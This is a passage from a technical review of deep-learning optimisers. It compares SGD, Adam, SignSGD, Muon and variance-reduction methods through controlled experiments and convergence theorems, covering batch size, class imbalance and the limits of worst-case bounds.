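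## What controlled studies say about the gap between SGD and Adam

Image classifiers and language models differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show why SGD does badly on language. Other researchers have tried to isolate the cause by changing one thing at a time, usually comparing SGD with Adam. Their results are also relevant to the theorems about SignSGD, a simplified form of Adam.

### SignSGD as a stand-in for Adam

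With β₁ = β₂ = 0, Adam's running averages m and v are g and g². Its step in each entry is then ηg/|g|, or η times the sign of g, which is the SignSGD step. Theorists often study SignSGD instead of Adam because each SignSGD step depends on a single gradient, whereas Adam divides by an average over the current gradient and many earlier ones.

With practical settings, Adam behaves like something between SignSGD and a method close to SGD. As β₂ approaches 1, v barely changes, so Adam acts like SGDM with a separate, nearly constant learning rate for each weight. Adam most resembles SignSGD with large batches, because the gradient then changes little between steps and m̂/√v̂ is close to +1 or −1. With small batches, many gradient entries keep changing sign, so Adam's steps are much smaller than SignSGD's.

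Zhang's thesis proves that Adam can diverge if β₂ is too small, and the proof covers SignSGD as a special case. Adam gets close to a stationary point if β₂ is above a threshold, which rises as the batch size falls.

### Training without noise

Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2020 that Adam outperforms SGD on language tasks because it is less affected by their heavy-tailed gradient noise. If this were the main cause, Adam's lead should shrink as batches grow and nearly disappear when every step uses the whole dataset.

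Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, tested whether noise is the main cause of the gap, using two image classifiers and three language tasks. They used five batch sizes for each task, up to the full dataset, and searched for the best constant learning rate for each optimiser at each batch size. For a small Transformer trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, they compared losses after about 3,200 steps at batch sizes from 16 to 26,520 sequences.

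On the language tasks, Adam's lead over SGD grew with the batch size and was largest with the full dataset. Larger batches make gradients less noisy, but this hardly helped SGD, whose loss after a given number of steps was similar at most batch sizes. Adam needed fewer steps to reach a given loss as the batch grew.

Kunstner and colleagues then tried simpler rules in place of Adam. Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by its ℓ2 norm, which changes only the length of a step, while SignSGD also changes its direction. With small batches, SignSGD was sometimes worse than plain SGD, as the noise floor in its bound would suggest. With the full dataset, it overtook normalised gradient descent and closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam, and it beat Adam on some tasks.

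Noise concentration (χ) cannot explain the gap that remains in full-batch training, which has no gradient noise. The separation theorem for SignSGD also has a noiseless term, in which SignSGD's advantage is a factor of d. The full-batch results fit this term better than the term with χ.

The full-batch runs were short because each step took a long time. One model took 320 steps in 8 to 10 hours, and another took only 60 steps, so the results may describe only the start of training. The pattern was also less clear for images. On CIFAR-10, SGD gained as much from larger batches as Adam did, possibly because of the network's batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics of the whole batch.

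### Rare words

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) proposed a cause of the gap that does not involve noise. The kth most common word makes up a share of ordinary text roughly proportional to 1/k. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens followed this rule exactly, all but the 1,000 most common tokens would together make up about a third of the text, although each would make up less than 0.01%. A model that fails on rare tokens therefore has a high overall loss.

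A toy loss shows why SGD would fail on rare classes. Suppose class k has one weight wₖ and contributes πₖwₖ²/2 to the loss, where πₖ is its frequency. Gradient descent multiplies wₖ by 1 − ηπₖ at each step. At η = 1/π₁, the weight for the most common class reaches zero in one step, but the weight for a class a thousand times rarer takes 693 steps to halve. Raising the learning rate doesn't solve this, because above 2/π₁ the run diverges on the most common class. SignSGD avoids the problem by moving every weight at the same speed, regardless of class frequency.

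To test the idea on real networks, the researchers made image datasets imbalanced. They added about 10,000 new classes of five images each to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by copying existing images and putting a barcode in one corner of each copy. Half of the images belonged to the ten original classes and half to the rare ones. On the original dataset, full-batch gradient descent and Adam both drove the training loss to zero. On the altered one, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both halves. SGD and Adam were about equal on a balanced subset of ImageNet, but Adam was ahead when the kth largest class had a size proportional to 1/k.

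These experiments are stronger evidence than a comparison of language and image tasks, because they change only the data, not the architecture. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped SGD.

Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that imbalance is the only cause, and it does not always slow SGD down. Gradient descent fits rare classes quickly if the training inputs are nearly orthogonal to one another. They also analysed a linear classifier in which each class has its own input direction. They proved that, with infinitely small steps, gradient descent lowers the loss of class k only as 1/(πₖt), whereas SignSGD lowers every class's loss exponentially at the same rate. They concede that this example favours SignSGD because the inputs line up with the weight axes, and that gradient descent could solve it in one huge step.

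### Small batches

For a fixed number of tokens, smaller batches give an optimiser more steps. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a language model with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens at three batch sizes. Both optimisers clipped gradients to an ℓ2 norm of at most 1. The table gives the best run for each batch size after a search over learning rate and momentum.

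| Batch size (sequences of 512 tokens) | Steps | Adam: perplexity | Adam: learning rate | SGDM: perplexity | SGDM: learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 40,000 | 28.8 | 0.001 | 30.8 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 10,000 | 28.2 | 0.002 | 33.1 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 2,500 | 29.4 | 0.005 | 65.9 | 0.5 |

SGDM's perplexity was 7% above Adam's at a batch size of 64 and more than double Adam's at 1,024. The larger batch size meant fewer steps, which Adam made up for with a higher learning rate, but SGDM's best rate was no higher at 1,024 than at 64. Curvature would explain this limit, because a larger batch reduces noise but does not raise the learning rate at which training becomes unstable in the steepest directions.

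SignSGD benefits from larger batches even at a fixed learning rate. Suppose the true slope for one parameter is 1% of the standard deviation of the noise in one example's gradient, and the noise is Gaussian. The sign of the batch gradient is right 50.4% of the time with one example, 54% with 100 and 84% with 10,000, so the average movement in the right direction is 0.8%, 8% and 68% of the learning rate. SGD's average movement is the learning rate times the slope at every batch size.

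At a batch size of 1,024, Srećković and colleagues also combined the direction of Adam's step with the length of SGDM's, and vice versa. The first combination did about as well as Adam, and the second did about as badly as SGDM. Like the full-batch comparison of SignSGD with normalised gradient descent, this suggests that SGD's main problem is the direction of its steps.

These runs are further evidence that Tao, Yu and Zhang's learning rates for SGD were too low. SGDM at a batch size of 256 reached a perplexity of 33, compared with about 930 in their nanoGPT runs, which used as many tokens per step and twice as many in total. The SGDM runs had a learning rate a hundred times higher, but they also used momentum and clipping, and the datasets and tokenisers differ.

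With even smaller batches, SGDM beat Adam on models with 410 million and one billion weights. But β₂ was fixed at 0.95 for every batch size, so the weight of an old gradient halved every 13.5 steps. This puts Adam at a disadvantage when each step contains few tokens. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping the half-life of v constant in tokens. With 512 sequences per batch, 13.5 steps is about 6,900 sequences, so a batch of one needs β₂ = 0.9999 to keep the same half-life.

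Marek and colleagues trained a model with 30 million weights at seven batch sizes from 1 to 4,096, and tuned the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ together at each one. Adam, Muon and SGD without momentum all did best at a batch size of one, where their losses were similar and less sensitive to tuning. The gaps between them widened as the batch grew. But tiny batches leave much of a modern processor idle.

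This makes it harder to attribute Adam's lead to protection from noise, whether the noise is heavy-tailed or concentrated in a few entries, because noise is strongest in small batches, where SGD does best. The class-imbalance explanation is easier to reconcile with the results. Srećković and colleagues found that SGDM was especially poor on rare tokens at a batch size of 1,024 but not at 64, and concluded that imbalance alone does not produce a gap. However, the smaller batch also allowed 16 times as many steps. In the toy loss, rare classes need many steps rather than clean gradients, so imbalance could still explain SGD's slowness at large batch sizes.

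### Changing the data and the architecture

*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, which Zhang and colleagues released in June 2026, tests these explanations across the widest range of tasks. For the main language comparison, they trained a GPT-style model with 50 million weights on one billion tokens of web text. At each batch size, they tried six learning rates and four momentum values for each optimiser, then compared each optimiser's best final training loss. The learning rates were mostly a factor of ten apart, so a finer search could change small gaps between the optimisers.

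At a batch size of 1,024, the best loss was 3.683 for Adam and 3.995 for SGDM, which is 8% higher. Replacing attention with gated convolutions, an older way to combine information from nearby tokens, widened the gap to about 10%, so the gap can occur without attention.

The gap can also appear without class imbalance. A model trained on the human genome, with a vocabulary of only five symbols and nearly even frequencies, had an 11% higher loss with SGDM than with Adam. SGDM's error was about 20% higher on a task that predicts a numerical property of molecules and so has no classes.

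Class imbalance does not always produce a large gap between SGD and Adam. Zhang and colleagues reproduced Kunstner and colleagues' result for a vision Transformer on imbalanced ImageNet, then used a more modern version of the network and added gradient clipping. The gap in loss fell from 0.183 to 0.012. They made these changes together, so the experiment does not show which one mattered most.

To test architecture separately, they changed ResNet-50, a classic convolutional image classifier, step by step towards ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network with features borrowed from Transformers. Each network trained for one pass over ImageNet-21K, about 13 million images, in batches of 1,024. In the table, a positive gap means SGDM had the lower loss, and percentages are relative to Adam's loss.

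| Network | Adam | SGDM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.133 | 5.337 | +13.0% |
| with layer normalisation | 7.725 | 7.162 | +7.3% |
| and a smoother activation function (GeLU) | 6.275 | 6.306 | −0.5% |
| and a separate filter for each channel | 6.071 | 6.791 | −11.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 5.955 | 6.880 | −15.5% |

Most of this shift comes from SGDM getting worse. Adam's loss fell by 0.18 between the first row and the last, while SGDM's rose by 1.54. The changes also interact. SGDM stays ahead by 10% of Adam's loss with only the smoother activation and by 11% with only the separate filters, but Adam is ahead with all three changes together.

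Zhang's thesis attributes Adam's success on Transformers to differences in curvature between blocks of weights, since one learning rate cannot suit every block. Srećković and colleagues examined this on a quadratic loss with nine weights in three blocks and curvatures from 1 to 5,000. Adam's lead over SGD was larger when each block contained similar curvatures than when each contained a mixture.

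The smoothness constants can explain why. L2 is 5,000 in both cases, but L∞, which limits SignSGD's progress, is about 15,000 when similar curvatures share a block and typically about 34,000 when they are mixed.

However, differences between blocks do not guarantee that Adam will outperform SGDM. A vision Transformer trained on ImageNet-21K with a batch size of 256 ended with a 12% lower loss with SGDM than with Adam.

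### Adam on the output layer

Zhang and colleagues also trained the 50-million-weight language model with Adam on some layers and SGDM on the rest.

| Layers trained with Adam | Final loss | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.995 | 0% |
| normalisation layers | 3.962 | 11% |
| embeddings | 3.891 | 33% |
| output head | 3.780 | 69% |
| all three | 3.719 | 88% |
| every layer | 3.683 | 100% |

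The result for the output head fits the class-imbalance explanation, because a rare token's row of weights rarely gets a large gradient. But the mixed runs also had separate learning rates and momentum values for the two groups of layers, so some of the 69% may not come from Adam itself.

If similar shares applied to Tao and colleagues' language models, much of Muon's lead over SGDM could come from using Adam to train the token matrix in the Muon runs.

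### The crossover batch size

Zhang and colleagues varied the batch size while keeping the number of training examples fixed, and found that SGDM did better with small batches and Adam with large ones. They call the point where the ranking reverses the "crossover batch size". It was largest for networks trained on ImageNet-21K, whether or not they were Transformers, which may help explain SGD's good reputation for image tasks. The same shift appeared with weight decay, in validation loss, and in larger models with 250 million weights for language and 128 million for images.

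On two networks, neither optimiser overtook the other at any batch size tested. Adam was ahead on the genome task even at a batch size of one, and SGDM was ahead on ResNet-50 even at 65,536.

SGDM's lead at small batch sizes depends partly on requiring Adam's β₁ and β₂ to be equal. When Zhang and colleagues tuned them separately on the language model, Adam matched SGDM, with β₂ = 0.999 at a batch size of 16 and 0.9999 at a batch size of one. The half-life rule of Marek and colleagues gives almost the same values if β₂ is 0.95 at a batch size of 1,024.

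The gap also depends on the length of training. On ImageNet-21K, the gap for the vision Transformer shrank with more passes over the data, whichever optimiser had been ahead. A small language model trained for 80 passes over 10 million tokens also reached a loss near zero with both optimisers, though SGDM took longer. Large language models usually train on most of their data only once, so SGDM has no later passes in which to close the gap.

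### A model based on two upper bounds

Zhang and colleagues explain the crossover with a theorem from Kovalev (2025), in *Understanding Gradient Orthogonalization for Deep Learning via Non-Euclidean Trust-Region Optimization*. The theorem covers methods that follow a momentum average and take steps of fixed length η in a chosen norm. With ℓ2 the method is normalised SGD, with ℓ∞ it is SignSGD, and with the operator norm it is Muon. Ignoring constants, the smallest gradient norm over T steps is on average at most

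Δ/(ηT) + ρσ/(αT) + √α·ρσ + Lη + Lη/α

α = 1 − β is the weight of the newest gradient in the momentum average, σ is the ℓ2 size of the batch noise, and L is the smoothness constant for the chosen norm. The factor ρ converts the noise from ℓ2 into the norm used in the guarantee. It is 1 for normalised SGD and √d for SignSGD.

Zhang and colleagues use normalised SGD to represent SGDM with clipping and SignSGD to represent Adam. They insert formulas for the best η and α in long runs. With N gradient evaluations in batches of B, and σ now the noise of a single example, the bound becomes

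(LΔ)^(1/4)·(ρσ)^(1/2)/N^(1/4) + (ρσ)²/√(LΔNB) + (LΔ)^(3/4)·B/((ρσ)^(1/2)·N^(3/4))

They then subtract the bound for normalised SGD from the bound for SignSGD. The first two terms always favour normalised SGD, because ρ is larger for SignSGD. The last term grows with the batch size, and it is smaller for SignSGD if

r = L∞/L2 < d^(1/3)

For a network with 50 million weights, the threshold is about 368. If r is above it, normalised SGD has the smaller bound at every batch size. If r is below it, SignSGD has the smaller bound, either at every batch size or from some batch size onwards.

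The ratio r depends on how evenly curvature is spread. On a bowl with 50 million weights that don't interact, r is about 18, far below the threshold, if the jth largest curvature is proportional to 1/j, and about 14,000 if it is proportional to 1/√j. For the toy loss with 50,000 word classes, r is 1/π₁, or about 11, which is below the threshold of 37.

The model allows all three patterns in the experiments: a crossover, Adam ahead throughout and SGDM ahead throughout. It rules out only a shift in advantage from Adam to SGDM as batches grow. Zhang and colleagues did not measure r on their networks, so they chose the regime for each network after seeing which optimiser won. The model's stand-ins are also least accurate at small batch sizes, where clipping rarely acts and SignSGD is much worse than Adam.

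The model also has a more basic problem. SignSGD's bound limits the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, while normalised SGD's limits the ℓ2 norm. For a network with d weights, the ℓ1 norm can be up to √d times as large as the ℓ2 norm, or about 7,000 times for 50 million weights, so the two bounds do not measure progress on the same scale. Both are also only upper bounds, so the method with the smaller bound does not necessarily train faster.

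In this comparison, the original form of Kovalev's bound is never lower for SignSGD than for normalised SGD. No term decreases as L or ρ grows, and both are at least as large for SignSGD. SignSGD's bound is therefore at least as high for any given η and α, and also when each method uses its best settings.

The crossover appears in the model only because the formula for α, √(LΔ)·B/(ρσ√N), exceeds 1 when batches are large. α is a weight in an average, so it cannot exceed 1. At any crossover in the model, the formula gives normalised SGD an α of at least about d^(1/4), or 84 for a network with 50 million parameters. It also gives normalised SGD too high a learning rate, and a lower one would remove SignSGD's apparent advantage. The experiments do show a crossover, but these bounds do not explain it.

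Converting both guarantees to the ℓ1 norm gives a more useful comparison. The conversion multiplies normalised SGD's bound by √d, and SignSGD then has the smaller bound in long runs at every batch size. The ratio of normalised SGD's bound to SignSGD's grows from (d/r)^(1/4) when noise dominates to (d/r)^(1/2) when noise is negligible, or from about 41 to about 1,700 for 50 million weights and r = 18. This growth agrees with the experiments, in which larger batches help Adam relative to SGDM, but the ratios are far too large and the ranking of the bounds never reverses.

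The separation theorems never rank SignSGD below SGD. They fix L∞ and take the worst case over every loss within that limit. L2 can then be anywhere from L∞/d to L∞, and it is large for the losses that are hard for SGD. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, L2 and L∞ can both vary from problem to problem, so SGD benefits when curvature is spread evenly and L2 is much smaller than L∞.

That benefit can let SGD match SignSGD in the ℓ1 norm when r equals d. SGD wins outright in the model only if it is also judged by the ℓ2 norm, in which its guarantee is strongest.

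## Theorems that misjudged optimisers in practice

The separation theorems and the language-model experiments at least both favour SignSGD and Muon over SGD. The gap between theory and practice has been wider for Adam, which provably fails to converge on some problems but trains most large models, and for variance reduction, which has a better convergence rate than SGD but rarely trains networks faster. There is also a gap for momentum, which almost everyone uses although it does not improve SGD's worst-case rate.

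### A convex problem on which Adam fails

Kingma and Ba's convergence guarantee for Adam on convex losses was wrong. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (ICLR 2018), Reddi, Kale and Kumar found the mistake and built a one-weight problem on which Adam converges to the worst possible point.

The guarantee concerned online optimisation, in which the loss function can change at every step, much as it does from batch to batch in training. A method's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weight, and the method converges in this sense if its average regret per step goes to zero.

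Suppose the weight x must stay between −1 and 1, and the losses 3x, −x and −x repeat forever. The three losses add up to x, so the best weight is −1. Reddi and colleagues run Adam on this problem with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, the value they use for a slope of 3. The table shows how far each method moves x, in multiples of the learning rate, once v has settled into its cycle.

| Gradient | SGD | Adam's v | Adam | AMSGrad |
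|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | 8.21 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| −1 | +1 | 1.72 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
| −1 | +1 | 1.07 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| whole cycle | −1 | | +0.68 | −0.35 |

SGD moves x towards −1, while Adam moves it towards +1, where it stays. The large gradient raises v at the same step that Adam uses it, so Adam divides it by 2.9. By the next two steps its contribution to v has mostly decayed, and Adam divides the small gradients by only 1.3 and 1.0. This resembles the one-weight example on which SignSGD fails, where a rare large gradient also has too little effect.

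Kingma and Ba's convergence proof for Adam assumed that a weight's effective learning rate, η/√v, never rises, but it rises whenever v falls fast enough. Reddi and colleagues proved that for every pair of constants with β₁ < √β₂ there is a convex problem on which Adam does not converge to the optimum, even if η shrinks over time. They proposed AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far, so a large gradient permanently lowers the effective learning rate.

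Practitioners choose constants that satisfy this condition, β₁ < √β₂. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, list BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose constants all satisfy it. GPT-3, for example, used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, so β₁ was below √β₂, which is about 0.97.

### How much the repair changed

In their own tests, Reddi and colleagues found that AMSGrad did as well as Adam or better, and clearly better on a small convolutional network. But Adam is still the more widely used of the two, according to Heilman and Mohanty. Adam's wider use is weak evidence about speed, since people often keep an optimiser out of habit.

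Better evidence comes from ADOPT, a later repair that divides each gradient by the running estimate of its size before adding it to the momentum. In Semenov and colleagues' benchmark of language-model optimisers, with batches of 16,000 tokens, ADOPT beat AdamW in the shortest runs but fell behind it in longer ones. With batches eight times larger, ADOPT was among the best optimisers in the longer runs. So removing the non-convergence problem changed the results about as much as changing the batch size did, and AdamW trained well without the repair.

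Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found a mistake in the proof for the repair, AMSGrad, too, and offered a corrected proof and a modified method. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives a simple non-convex problem on which AMSGrad converges to a local maximum.

### Choosing the problem after the constants

Reddi and colleagues choose β₁ and β₂ first and then build a problem on which Adam fails to converge, whereas a practitioner starts with a problem and tunes the constants to it. The lower bounds for SGD are less informative about practice for the same reason. On the repeating losses 3x, −x and −x, Adam with its default constants of 0.9 and 0.999 moves x the right way, by about half a learning rate per cycle, because v, its running average of squared gradients, barely changes within a cycle.

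The same holds for a harder problem from Reddi and colleagues' experiments, in which one gradient of 1,010 follows every hundred gradients of −10. They ran Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, and x moved to the wrong end. The calculation behind the table gives the same result at β₂ = 0.999, but at 0.9999 Adam moves the right way. When informative gradients are rarer, β₂ has to be closer to 1 so that v retains them for longer.

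*Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022), which Zhang wrote with four co-authors and later included in his thesis, proves this for non-convex losses. The threshold for β₂ above which Adam gets close to a stationary point comes from this paper and depends on n, the number of batches in the dataset. How close Adam gets depends on the noise and on 1 − β₂. In sweeps over β₁ and β₂ on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhang found that Adam trained reliably when β₂ was large and erratically when it was small.

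The theorem explains Adam's success only qualitatively. It requires 1 − β₂ to be at most a constant times (1 − β₁ⁿ)/n⁵. With a thousand batches and a constant of one, 1 − β₂ would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵, whereas the default is 10⁻³. The bound on the gradient also contains the factor 1/(1 − β₂), so at that setting it would not be useful until after about 10³⁰ steps. Practitioners can still use the direction of the effect. Zhang advises raising β₂ when batches are small, which agrees with the half-life rule of Marek and colleagues.

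Reddi and colleagues had already written that the constants must depend on the problem, but they thought this would mean separate constants for each weight, which would defeat the purpose of an adaptive method. Zhang's result shows that one pair of constants can be enough for the whole network.

Heilman and Mohanty have since strengthened the original counterexample. They show that Adam fails on slopes of 2 + δ, −1 and −1 for every β₁ and β₂, including pairs the older theorem left out, if δ is small enough. They extend the result to AdamW and Muon, and for Adam to losses drawn in random order. The slopes no longer have to grow as the constants approach one, but δ has to shrink. Their formulas imply that δ must be below about 0.00005 at Adam's default constants. Adam then still ends at the wrong end of the interval, but its average loss there is only about 0.00004 above the best possible,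 while single losses are as large as 2. As the theorem states, the average regret does not vanish, but it would be too small to notice when training a network.

### Variance reduction and the ε⁻³ rate

Variance reduction looked more promising, because theory predicted an improvement rather than a failure. If each example's gradient changes smoothly with the weights, methods that reuse old gradients to cancel noise need on the order of ε⁻³ gradient evaluations to reach a gradient norm of ε, while SGD needs on the order of ε⁻⁴. With constants set to one and ε = 0.01, that is one million evaluations instead of 100 million.

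The simplest such method, SVRG, stores a snapshot w̃ of the weights from time to time and computes the full gradient ∇f(w̃) there. Each later step draws an example i and uses

gᵢ(w) − gᵢ(w̃) + ∇f(w̃)

instead of gᵢ(w). If w is still close to w̃, example i has almost the same noise at both points and the noise cancels. If w has moved so far that the two noises are unrelated, subtracting one from the other doubles the variance. SVRG with one snapshot per pass over the data also needs three gradient evaluations for each one that SGD needs, so it has to cut the variance to below a third to break even. For noise of equal size at both points, that requires a correlation above 5/6.

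Defazio and Bottou (2018), in *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning*, measured the variance while training four image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They first removed several practical obstacles. For example, training code usually crops and flips each image at random, so they used the same crop and flip for an image at the snapshot and at the later step. They also stopped the second gradient evaluation from corrupting batch normalisation's running statistics, because this corruption made training diverge.

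On LeNet, an old network with 62,000 weights, SVRG cut the variance by a factor of two to four early in training. On two modern networks with about 1.5 and 1.7 million weights, it raised the variance for most of every epoch until the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 150. After about eight steps, 2% of the way through an epoch, the reduction had fallen to a factor of two, and by 11% the variance was higher than SGD's. Taking snapshots more often would therefore have added far more computation than it saved.

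The larger networks' gradients might have changed faster with distance, or their weights might have moved further. Defazio and Bottou measured both quantities on LeNet and on a DenseNet, one of the modern networks. The gradients changed by a similar amount per unit of distance, but the DenseNet's weights moved away from the snapshot much faster. The proofs assume steps short enough for old gradients to stay relevant, but the experiments used an ordinary learning rate of 0.1.

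Test error showed the same pattern, with SVRG slightly faster than SGD on LeNet and slightly slower on the DenseNet and an ImageNet classifier, even without counting its extra gradient evaluations. Switching it on late in training, when the learning rate is lower and the variance does fall, did not improve accuracy either. The theorem bounds gradient norms, not test error, but the variance measurements show directly that the noise was not cancelling. Earlier successes had come from small networks trained on MNIST, and Defazio and Bottou concluded that MNIST is a poor test for optimisers. They did not rule out variance reduction for deep learning, and suggested combining it with methods such as Adam.

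### Attempts to rescue variance reduction

Tondji, Kashubin and Cisse (2021), in *Variance Reduction in Deep Learning*, kept several momentum averages for clusters of similar data and reported faster convergence on CIFAR and ImageNet. Another line of work removes the snapshot. STORM, which Cutkosky and Orabona published in 2019, computes the gradient of the current batch at both the current and the previous weights:

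m ← β(m + g(wₜ) − g(wₜ₋₁)) + (1 − β)g(wₜ)

The old average m estimates the gradient at the previous weights, and the difference updates that estimate for the current weights. The two sets of weights are only one step apart, so the noise in the difference largely cancels, which avoids the problem of stale snapshots.

In *MARS*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined this with AdamW for language models, which rarely use random image crops, batch normalisation or dropout. They multiplied the correction by γ, usually between 0 and 1, so that γ = 0 gives AdamW and γ = 1 gives STORM's momentum. On a GPT-2 model with 770 million weights, AdamW needed 50 billion tokens to reach a validation loss of 2.58 and MARS needed 28 billion. They also proved that the gradient norm falls as T^(−1/3), compared with T^(−1/4) for AdamW.

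The theorem does not explain the result, however, because most of the experiments used an approximation. To avoid a second gradient evaluation, Yuan and colleagues replaced g(wₜ₋₁) on the current batch with the gradient they had already computed on the previous batch. The noise in the two batches is unrelated, so it does not cancel. With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the approximation is exactly Nesterov momentum, an old variant that gives extra weight to the newest gradient. Its average has about 34% more noise variance than that of ordinary momentum. The exact version, in which noise can cancel, was only marginally better in their tests.

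The proof for the AdamW version also departs from practice by shrinking 1 − β₂ as the inverse square of the step number. After a thousand steps, a new squared gradient has a coefficient of at most one millionth in v, so the method behaves almost like momentum SGD with a fixed learning rate for each parameter.

Independent tests also suggest that the gains from MARS come mostly from something other than the ε⁻³ mechanism, though it may still be a good optimiser. A method that removes noise should help most with small batches, which have the most noise, but Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens and came second with batches of a million. Wen and colleagues measured an average speedup of less than 1.2 times, compared with 1.8 times in the GPT-2 experiment. *MARS-M* (2025) adds the same correction to Muon and reports steady but modest gains over Moonlight,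 a version of Muon for large language models.

### Momentum without a better rate

Momentum does not improve SGD's worst-case convergence rate. Tao and colleagues proved that SGD with momentum has the same rate as SGD on their matrix class, and SGD is already optimal on the standard class. Yet Reddi and colleagues remarked that momentum seems to improve deep learning results significantly.

The common explanation for this, that momentum averages out noise, applies to single steps but much less to many steps taken together. With β = 0.9, the noise variance of a single step is only 1/19 of SGD's. But each gradient also contributes to later steps, and its contributions add up to η times the gradient, as in SGD. Consecutive steps therefore share most of their noise, and over a thousand steps the noise moves the weights almost as far as it would without momentum. Defazio and Bottou blamed a similar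 correlation between steps for the weak link between SVRG's lower variance and its speed.

Using momentum to spread each gradient over ten steps makes almost no difference if the learning rate is so small that the gradient hardly changes over those steps. In *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (2023), Wang, Malladi and colleagues proved that SGD behaves similarly with and without momentum when the learning rate is small and noise is the main source of instability. In their experiments, momentum had limited benefits in training on ImageNet with small and medium batches and in fine-tuning language models. This fits the result of Marek and colleagues that SGD without momentum nearly matched Adam at a batch size of one.

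Momentum helps when curvature, rather than noise, limits the learning rate. On a quadratic loss with exact gradients and two weights, one with curvature 1,000 and the other with curvature 1, gradient descent diverges along the steep weight unless its learning rate is below 0.002. At the best rate, it needs about 2,300 steps to reduce both weights' distances from the minimum to 1% of their starting values. Momentum needs about 115 steps with β = 0.88 and a learning rate of 0.03. Along the steep weight, successive gradients have opposite signs and partly cancel in momentum's running average, so it remains stable at a rate that would make gradient descent diverge. Along the shallow weight, successive gradients have the same sign, so the higher rate takes full effect.

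Large batches reduce the noise and bring training closer to the case where momentum has an advantage over plain SGD. Worst-case rates for the standard problem class do not show this advantage, partly because the hardest problems in the class are not bowl-shaped. In addition, as ε shrinks, the best learning rate for a noisy problem falls until momentum and plain SGD are almost the same method.

### What the theorems had claimed

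In all these cases, the proofs use learning rates or averaging constants that differ from those a practitioner would choose. The counterexamples to Adam fix β₁ and β₂ first, then construct a problem on which Adam fails with those values. The ε⁻³ proofs keep steps small enough that old gradients remain useful, and SGD's worst-case bounds are tightest at learning rates so low that momentum gives no benefit. In practice, tuning leads to different settings, usually with higher learning rates.

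A theorist can fairly reply that each of these theorems is correct for its own problem class, and that worst-case bounds were never meant to predict how fast a typical network trains. Reddi and colleagues called their example carefully constructed and claimed only that similar problems might plausibly slow Adam down in practice. They also showed that a proof others had relied on for more than three years was wrong.

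The reply is weaker when a paper uses the rate to recommend an optimiser. Reddi and colleagues offered AMSGrad as a remedy for failures that people had seen in training, and Yuan and colleagues presented a better rate alongside lower losses from a method that the proof did not cover. In both papers the rate predicted the gain poorly, but researchers could test the mechanism behind it, namely whether v forgets rare gradients too quickly and whether old and new gradients share their noise. Defazio and Bottou measured that shared noise on a few networks, which was more informative than the exponent of ε.

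## Theories that model a training run instead of the worst case

Some theories start from one particular loss, usually much simpler than a network's, rather than the whole problem class that the separation theorems cover. They calculate how that loss will fall or which settings will work best, so they can rank the same two optimisers differently on different data or at different batch sizes.

### A bowl with noise

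The noisy quadratic model is a bowl-shaped loss, ½(h₁w₁² + … + h_d w_d²), with Gaussian noise of variance cᵢ/B in gradient entry i for batches of B examples. Guodong Zhang and colleagues used it in 2019 to analyse momentum and preconditioning, which means rescaling the gradient differently in different directions. Its inputs are the curvatures hᵢ, the noise levels cᵢ and the starting weights. Under SGD, the average squared distance of one weight from the minimum follows an exact rule:

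E wₜ₊₁² = (1 − ηh)² E wₜ² + η²c/B

Repeating the rule gives the expected loss at every step, with no inequalities.

*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) uses the model to compare SGD with Newton's method, which divides each gradient entry by its curvature. This makes all weights approach the minimum at the same rate, but dividing by a small curvature also magnifies the noise. Suppose a steep weight has curvature 1 and no noise, while a flat one has curvature 0.01 and noise variance 7. The steep weight starts at 100 and the flat one at 10, and each method can process 1,000 examples in total. The table gives the expected final loss at each method's best constant learning rate.

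| Batch size | Steps | SGD | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.21 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

In a single step, SGD barely moves the flat weight, while Newton's method takes it to the minimum, apart from some noise. Over 1,000 steps, SGD has time to move the flat weight, and Newton's method does worse because it magnifies the noise. Dang and colleagues prove that such a reversal exists for every large enough budget, even when both methods use tuned momentum.

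Dang and colleagues then trained language models on about 1.7 billion tokens, tuning five optimisers separately at each of four batch sizes. SOAP was best at batch sizes up to a million tokens, by as much as 0.012 in loss. At two million it came third, 0.021 behind Shampoo. The theoretical model explains how such a reversal can happen, but they did not use it to calculate the batch size at which this one would occur.

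A second experiment tested the mechanism more directly by making the batch 16 times larger partway through a run with Muon, while keeping small-batch updates in the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions. In runs that branched off between steps 1,000 and 9,000, this removed 35% to 59.5% of the extra loss that the larger batch caused. Keeping small-batch updates in 768 random directions changed that extra loss by at most 3%. Directions with different curvature therefore seem to need different settings, although the effect vanished once the learning rate had decayed.

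### Steps replaced by a random path

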